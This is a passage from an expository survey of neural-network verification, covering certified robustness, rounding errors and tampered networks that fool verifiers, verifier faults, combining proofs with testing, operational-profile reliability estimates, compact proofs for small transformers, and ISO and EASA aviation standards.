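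These certificates are all correct, because the classifier's answer is constant within the ball around the altered image and the original is outside that ball. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) likewise warns that certificates cannot distinguish clean images from adversarial ones, and adds that they can help an attacker. A certificate shows that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance, so the attacker can skip that part of the search. An attack that used certificates this way found the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks.

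Changing the radius ε cannot ensure that a verified region both includes images with the same right label and excludes images with a different one. Suppose the closest image with a different right label is at distance 0.3 from a photograph, and a brighter version of the photograph, with the same right label, is at distance 0.5. A guarantee for ε = 0.2 does not cover the brighter version, and a guarantee for ε = 0.5 forces a mistake on the image at 0.3. A better measure of distance would always place images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could label every new image correctly by copying the label of the closest known image.

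### Regions learned from images

One alternative is to learn from data how images vary. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, use a latent variable model, in which an encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder turns codes back into images. Training arranges the codes so that nearby ones stand for similar images. A region is then a set of codes:

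- A segment is the line between the codes of two images, such as an object in two poses.
- An axis region varies only the numbers that training has linked to one attribute, such as the viewing angle.
- A cube contains all codes within ε of an image's code, and should capture the variation that is common in the dataset.

Turning an object changes many pixels by large amounts, so a ball of pixel values that covered the turn would also contain a huge number of unrealistic images. A line of codes can describe the same turn with far fewer unrealistic images.

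Earlier methods passed the region through the decoder and then the whole classifier, which worked only for small networks. Hanspal and Lomuscio attach an encoder to the output of the classifier's early layers and make it invertible, so that each code corresponds to exactly one output of those layers. The verifier then only has to check the inverse of this encoder and the classifier's remaining layers. If it finds a counterexample, the decoder turns the code into an image that a person can inspect.

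Such a region may contain images outside the intended variation or omit some that belong to it, and the paper measures how often this happens. The right label can therefore change inside the region. Some codes may also correspond to no real image, as with embedded sentences. The classifier's own early layers help define the region, so its boundaries depend partly on the network being examined, as they do for regions defined by active neurons. The method is most useful for changes such as pose, which are hard to describe with a formula.

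### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Even if the right label is constant throughout a region, the proof usually concerns a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers round. The common 32-bit format stores about seven significant digits and cannot represent 16,777,217 (which is 2^24 + 1), so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216. The order of a calculation then affects its result:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

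(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

The exact sum is 1, so a verifier could correctly prove that it is greater than 0.5, but a program that adds from left to right gets 0.

Sound verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. These bounds contain the network's exact output, but not necessarily the output that another program computes on another machine.

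In ordinary networks, the difference between exact and floating-point results is usually tiny. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which developers often use in place of other S-shaped functions (sigmoids) that take more computation. Its exact value never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. An error of this size can change a label only if the margin is almost zero.

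When a program adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, the result differs from the exact sum by at most about

(n − 1) · 2^−24 · (sum of the absolute values of the numbers).

This limit is about 0.0004 for a neuron that adds 784 numbers with an average size of 0.01, and 4 for the three numbers in the example above. The rounding error can therefore be large when very large numbers cancel each other. A verifier could widen its bounds by this limit at every neuron to allow for any order of addition, but the bounds would become looser with every layer. Many specialised chips use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, for which rounding errors are thousands of times as large.

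Manino and colleagues also provide some evidence of how often rounding matters in networks that nobody has tampered with. They translated two sets of queries from the 2022 verification competition into C programs that use 32-bit arithmetic. Of the 208 queries that verifiers had refuted, two (about 1%) had no counterexample that still worked in the C program. The networks were small, and the result covers only counterexamples, so it does not show how many proofs would fail.

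### Networks altered to exploit rounding

Someone who tampers with a network can make the effect of rounding as large as they like. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, altered an MNIST network so that small differences in rounding switch it between normal and faulty behaviour, whatever the input. The altered network's test accuracy was either 98.11% or 0.11%, depending on the hardware, software and number format.

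Szász and colleagues then gave four kinds of altered network to eight verifiers, including versions of CROWN with branch and bound. All the verifiers detected the fault in one kind, and all missed it in two others. One of the missed kinds behaves normally in one number format and fails in another, so the danger is real if developers verify a network in one format and run it in the other. The other missed kind behaved normally in all eight environments the researchers tried. It shows that the verifiers' limits can be wrong in principle, but nobody has yet seen it fail in use.

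An attacker needs access to the network's weights, so developers are most at risk when they verify a network that somebody else supplied. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds hold for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same number format, rounding and order of additions, and if that order never changes. On many systems the order changes from run to run because the computer divides the work among parallel processors. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the lowest possible result over all orders is NP-hard. Arithmetic with a fixed number of decimal places might avoid the problem because it limits the rounding error in advance.

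Rounding can affect the verifier too. Le and Cao point out that in the 2025 verification competition, the same verification sometimes gave different results on different hardware.

### Faults in verifiers

To prove something about the program that actually runs, one can try to verify its code. General-purpose software verifiers do this for C programs and account for the rounding of each operation. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 C programs, which ranged from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The researchers knew the right verdict for each program in advance, in most cases from how they had built it or from checking every possible input.

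On average, the eight verifiers gave the right verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and no verdict within 15 minutes in the rest. Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms and only ten were false proofs. The verifiers reported 265 proofs, and all ten false ones came from a program called PeSCo. Many of the false alarms concerned standard mathematical functions whose code the verifiers did not have. When the researchers supplied this code, nearly all the false alarms from two of the verifiers disappeared on the affected programs.

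These tools cannot yet replace neural-network verifiers. The average verifier correctly settled less than 10% of the queries for every type of complete network in the collection, and at most 3% for the networks from the verification competition.

Programming errors in a verifier can also go unnoticed for years. Manino and colleagues help to develop ESBMC, one of the eight verifiers, and ran its older versions on the same collection. The 2022 and 2023 versions reported many false proofs because of a bug in code unrelated to neural networks. The developers discovered the bug only when an earlier version of the collection appeared. After they fixed it, wrong verdicts fell from 295 to zero, but the 2025 version gave ten.

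### Proofs that a second program checks

Users have to trust less software if a verifier also produces a certificate that a simpler program can check. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to neural networks using Lean, a programming language with a small core program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. An outside verifier can search for the bounds by any method. TorchLean then checks the certificate against its own definition of the network, so a mistake in the search cannot make it accept a false claim.

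Developers normally export a trained network to another file format before they verify it, and the exported version may treat the edges of an image differently or handle the data in another order. The verifier may then produce a valid proof about a different network from the one in use. *TorchLean* instead uses the same definition to train, run and verify the network. Before a network runs, Lean also rejects it if its layers do not fit together.

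*TorchLean*'s checks cover the network's structure, interval bounds and CROWN-type linear bounds. *TorchLean* includes a formal model of 32-bit arithmetic, so developers can state claims about rounded calculations as well as exact ones. The checks do not cover the code that runs on graphics processors or outside software such as PyTorch. George and colleagues mark these as parts that users have to trust. A network on a graphics processor may therefore add its numbers in an order that the proof does not cover.

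### Testing the deployed system

Testing the deployed system avoids the rounding problem for the inputs tested, because it uses the actual code and hardware. It would expose the altered networks of Szász and colleagues almost immediately, since a network with 0.11% accuracy misclassifies nearly every test image.

The test has to run the network exactly as it will run in use. On the same graphics processor and software, one of the altered networks was 98.11% accurate when it classified ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it classified them one at a time. Developers who tested it only in batches of ten would have missed this failure.

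## Can a proof and a test be combined into one failure rate?

Suppose that a classifier's verified regions cover 30% of the inputs it meets in use, and that it makes no errors inside them. Developers also test it on 10,000 random inputs from use and find no errors. About 7,000 of these inputs lie outside the regions, so by the rule of three the error rate there is at most 3/7,000, with 95% confidence. Since 70% of all inputs lie outside, the overall error rate is at most

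0.7 × 3/7,000 = 0.03%.

The test alone gives the same bound, because 3/10,000 is also 0.03%. The proof didn't help because the developers ran about 3,000 tests on inputs whose results they already knew.

To benefit from the proof, the developers have to limit testing to inputs outside the regions. If the regions are boxes, a program can check whether an input is inside by comparing its coordinates with the limits of each box. They can then draw about 14,300 inputs, discard the roughly 4,300 that fall inside, and label the other 10,000. If the classifier makes no errors on these, the bound is 0.7 × 3/10,000 = 0.021%. They would get the same bound from 14,300 labelled tests without the proof, so the proof saves them from labelling about 4,300 inputs.

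In general, for coverage c and n error-free tests outside the regions, the bound is (1 − c)·3/n:

| Coverage | Bound from 10,000 error-free tests outside the regions |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.03% |
| 3% | 0.029% |
| 30% | 0.021% |
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 0.00003% |

If a proof covers one input in a million, it removes the need for about one test label in a million. For photographs, the usual balls around known images probably cover less than 3% of new ones, so the gain is negligible there too. Proofs can replace most of the testing only if coverage is close to 100%, which is realistic mainly for systems with a few meaningful input variables, such as collision avoidance.

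### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the developers know the coverage. They can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, which are usually easy to collect. If 3,000 of 10,000 such inputs fall inside the regions, the coverage is at least 29.2% with 95% confidence, and the bound on the failure rate rises only from 0.021% to 0.0212%. Both 95% claims hold together with at least 90% confidence. If the inputs later change, the developers can measure the coverage again without labels, but they have to repeat the labelled tests outside the regions.

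The assumption that the correct label is constant within each region is harder to justify. If a share q of the inputs inside the regions has a different correct label, the classifier gets all of them wrong, which adds 0.3·q to the error rate. A q of 0.03% would cancel the proof's gain of 0.009 percentage points. To rule out a share that large by sampling, the developers would need 10,000 labelled inputs from inside the regions, more than twice as many as the proof saved.

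A proof therefore reduces the testing needed only if developers have another reason to be sure of the right answer throughout a region. The rules for the collision-avoidance networks provide such a reason because they follow from the system's purpose, and "failure" there means breaking a rule.

### Weighting errors by how often they occur

A system's operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in use. To show why it matters, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, cite an older study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs were so rare that users would have needed 5,000 years of normal operation to reveal them. Fixing such bugs hardly changes how often the software fails. The same applies to many adversarial examples, unless somebody is looking for them. Zhao and colleagues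 leave out malicious attacks because an attacker's behaviour is hard to describe with a probability distribution.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the same group divides the input space into small cells that do not overlap. If Op_i is the probability that an input from use falls in cell i, and λ_i is the classifier's error rate within that cell, the overall error rate is

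λ = Op_1·λ_1 + Op_2·λ_2 + … + Op_m·λ_m.

The opening example is the simplest case, with one cell for all the verified regions, where the error rate is zero, and one cell for everything else.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on a task set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes that can be thought of as red and green traffic lights. The closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide, and assumed that each cell has one right label.

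The method estimates each cell's probability by placing a smooth bump on every known data point and taking the total height of the bumps at the cell's centre. It estimates the cell's error rate as the share of random points in the cell that the classifier labels wrongly. The right label comes from the known data points in the cell. If their labels differ, the method sets the error rate to 100%. If the cell contains no data points, the method treats the classifier's majority label on the random points as right.

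A verifier can replace the random points. If it proves that the classifier is right on 80% of a cell, the error rate there is at most 20%, provided that inputs are spread evenly within the cell. (Zhao and colleagues write that one can set the error rate to the proved share, but by their own definition it should be the unproved share.)

### Estimates that disagree with the test error

Zhao and colleagues also tried two invented sets of points and two collections of images:

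| Data | Test error | Average error rate of the cells | Weighted by operational profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Invented points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Invented points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The weighting raises the estimate for the Siemens points because both the errors and the inputs are concentrated near the border between the classes.

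Zhao and colleagues assume that their data are a random sample from the operational profile. If so, the test error estimates the overall error rate, and the estimate in the last column should match it apart from sampling error. But that estimate is about a quarter of the test error for the Siemens points and about a tenth for the sparse points. Zhao and colleagues read the low cell error rates as a sign that the networks are robust.

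The rule for empty cells is a more likely explanation. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, that answer counts as right because the label comes from the classifier's own vote. The method can find errors in an empty cell only if the classifier's answers there differ. This would also explain why the gap is largest for the sparse data, where more cells are empty. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption if the classifier does very badly in some parts of the input space.

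Their 97.5% upper limit for the Siemens points is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. It allows for sampling error but not for mistakes in the assumptions, so it gives false confidence. (The printed limits fit their formula only if the column of variances actually contains standard deviations.)

### Too many cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values. Dividing each pixel's range into ten intervals would produce 10^784 cells for MNIST. So for the image datasets, Zhao and colleagues trained a network to compress each image to 8 numbers (MNIST) or 16 (CIFAR-10), divided the space of these numbers into cells, and examined only the most probable ones. At the reported speeds, examining the 170,000 MNIST cells took about 20 hours of computation, and examining the 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells took about 43.

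One suggestion is to examine enough cells of the input space to cover, say, 99% of use and assume an error rate of 100% in the rest. The bound on the overall error rate can then never be lower than 1%. A hundred labelled tests with one error would give a similar estimate, though a less certain one.

The cells contain compressed images, but the classifier takes pixels as input, so the program measured errors in balls of pixel values around sample images from each cell. This method assumes that inputs are spread evenly within a ball. Real photographs do not vary that way, because neighbouring pixels usually change together. This is probably one reason why the estimate for CIFAR-10 is almost three times the test error.

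### From a classifier to a vehicle

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to whole machines. Engineers often analyse these with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of smaller failures. In one example, an underwater vehicle misclassifies an object, plans a bad path and comes too close to an oil pipe. To calculate the probability of the accident, engineers need a probability for each smaller failure, and a list of verified regions does not give them one for the misclassification.

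Dong and colleagues no longer try to cover the input space. They compress the known images, estimate how probable each one is in use, and choose k of them at random. Around each chosen image, they measure the error rate λ_i in a ball of pixel values. With weights w_i for the estimated probabilities, the overall estimate is

(w_1·λ_1 + … + w_k·λ_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k).

This extends to new images only in the way that a test score does, by treating the chosen images as a sample.

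Dong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects in a tank, and to a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs. Each underwater image has 196,608 colour values, which the program compressed to eight numbers. Adversarial training lowered the estimated error rate for the underwater vehicle, but for the ground vehicle it reduced the average precision (a measure of how well the network detects the signs) from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. They warn that such a large loss can make the system less reliable.

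On CIFAR-10, adversarial training almost doubled the test error, from 8.5% to 16.3%, but lowered the paper's estimate of the error rate. The estimate assumes noise within the balls, which allow each colour value to change by up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps. The estimate may be right if strong random noise affects every photograph. But if a camera delivers photographs like those in the test set, the test error is the better guide, and the training made the classifier worse. Developers have to find out which case describes their camera before choosing between the two networks.

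Dong and colleagues list several unsolved problems:

- learning the operational profile when inputs have many dimensions and data are sparse;
- finding the right label where nobody has labelled anything;
- knowing how inputs vary within a small region;
- measuring the rate of very rare errors;
- choosing a fair sample from an enormous number of regions.

They expect these to be easier for self-driving cars, which have recorded millions of miles of driving. They also doubt that any other method is equally rigorous with weaker assumptions. For natural inputs, however, testing on a random sample from actual use gives a failure rate without estimating the profile or assuming anything about the inside of a region. This test needs many labels if errors are rare, and a combined method could help mainly by reducing that number.

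### How much of a region fails

Dong and colleagues prefer to measure the fraction of a region that the classifier gets wrong, rather than check whether the region contains any counterexample, because every application tolerates some risk. A verifier can compute guaranteed bounds on this fraction by dividing the region into parts.

For example, the two-input network from an earlier section gives the wrong answer in the square for ε = 0.2 wherever x2 is below 0.25. If a program cuts the square into four strips by x2, a verifier can prove that the classifier is right in the upper three. The lowest strip contains both right and wrong answers, so the failing fraction is at most a quarter. With eight strips, the verifier can prove that the classifier is wrong throughout the lowest strip and right in the other seven, apart from the shared edge, which has no area. The failing fraction is then exactly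 one eighth. Li and colleagues' program for the collision-avoidance networks does the same but weights each box by its probability instead of its volume.

With hundreds of inputs there are too many parts to check, so programs estimate the fraction by sampling. If errors are very rare, adaptive multilevel splitting, which Dong and colleagues use for images, needs far fewer points than plain random sampling. The program draws random points, finds the margin that a tenth of them fall below, and generates new points below that margin. It repeats this until it reaches negative margins, which are errors. Each round reduces the probability by a factor of ten, so reaching one in a million takes six rounds, or about 6,000 points at 1,000 per round.

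The result is an estimate that may miss a cluster of errors far from the points from earlier rounds. Even a guaranteed limit on the fraction is useful only against random variation, because an attacker can search for errors that random points almost never hit.

### Proving an accuracy

Developers can prove a lower bound on a small enough model's accuracy over all possible inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 small transformers that have to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. All 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs count as equally likely. The bound covers every input and the right answer is always known, so coverage and changing labels are not problems.

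The simplest proof is to run the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by studying how the models work. They found that a model gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size. It then uses these weights to average the signals that stand for the numbers, so the signal for the largest number dominates.

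Because the model averages, it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The model is right on a given input if it is right on every such input that has the same largest and last numbers and takes its other number from the given input. There are at most 64^3 = 262,144 combinations of three numbers to check, instead of 16.8 million inputs.

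Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three. They bound each part of the calculation separately and add up the worst cases, even if no single input produces all of them. This can make the total bound loose, and interval bounds are loose for the same reason. One remedy is to move the average effect of a number shared by two parts from one part to the other before taking the worst cases, which keeps most of that number's influence together.

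| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Operations, about |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.31% | 2^25 |
| Limit the parts separately, with the remedy | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| Limit the parts separately, without it | 34.9% | 2^21 |

Checking combinations of three takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and loses less than five points of accuracy. The next step reduces the number of operations by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points. Among the shorter proofs, the bounds were tighter for models whose weights matched the simplified description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations of how a network works, since a better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

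A test would give a tighter upper bound on the error rate here. A model with 99.92% accuracy makes about eight errors on 10,000 random inputs, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 0.14%. The second proof in the table shows with certainty that the error rate is at most 4.7% on average.

Such proofs are hard to extend to larger models mainly because small approximation errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues simplified several tables of weights at once and assumed the worst combination of errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. They also had to write each type of proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which breaks a network's internal values into simpler features.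 For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model.

### The international standard on formal methods

In their standard on proofs about neural networks, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023), the international standards bodies ISO and IEC describe formal methods (the general name for such proofs) as complementary to other methods. Statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under changing conditions, but proving it requires formal analysis.

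Developers who claim stability under the standard must state the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property they expect. The property must hold for every input in the stated set, not just for test or training examples. The claim also relies on knowing the right output in advance, which is the constant-label assumption from the opening example. To compare two networks fairly, developers must use the same task, set of inputs and objective for both.

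ISO/IEC warn that a guarantee around one test example does not extend to other examples. They contrast it with a guarantee over all possible inputs, which is easier to define when each input has a meaning, as in collision avoidance. Their standard explains how to select and apply proofs as evidence about robustness, which they count as one part of reliability. A proof that follows the standard is therefore not by itself a claim about the failure rate in use.

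### European aviation rules

Aviation regulators need evidence about whole systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out what it expects of developers in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work together with one (Level 2). Guidance for more autonomous systems is to follow. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain the guidance from the aircraft industry's point of view in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Developers have to measure performance on independent data that reflect operating conditions. They must also show that the model does not degrade when it is moved from the training computer to the aircraft, which addresses the rounding problems described in the previous section.

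Another objective, LM-04, calls for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning limits on how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to a held-out test set, gives a simple bound of this kind. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers typically combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis, which can include robustness guarantees. Proof and testing support the same objective, but the examples in this section suggest that a robustness guarantee contributes little to such a bound unless its coverage is high.

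*IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study by EASA and the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, concludes that formal methods can help meet several of the guidance's key objectives by assessing whether a model is stable and robust and behaves as intended. It does not recommend particular tools. For now, EASA does not accept machine learning in the most safety-critical components, whatever the evidence.

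The US Federal Aviation Administration has started from individual applications instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The regulator and the company chose this task because a wrong recommendation poses little danger, and they agreed on what evidence would be acceptable. The company's initial submission included test results for accuracy and reliability, and descriptions of the training data and the network's operating conditions.

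Binding European rules are still in preparation. In 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the agency as still moving towards binding requirements.

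Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that regulators have not yet issued guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. A developer who wanted the regulator to accept 4,300 fewer tests, as in the opening example, would therefore have to convince it case by case that the coverage estimate is sound and that the correct label is constant within each region.
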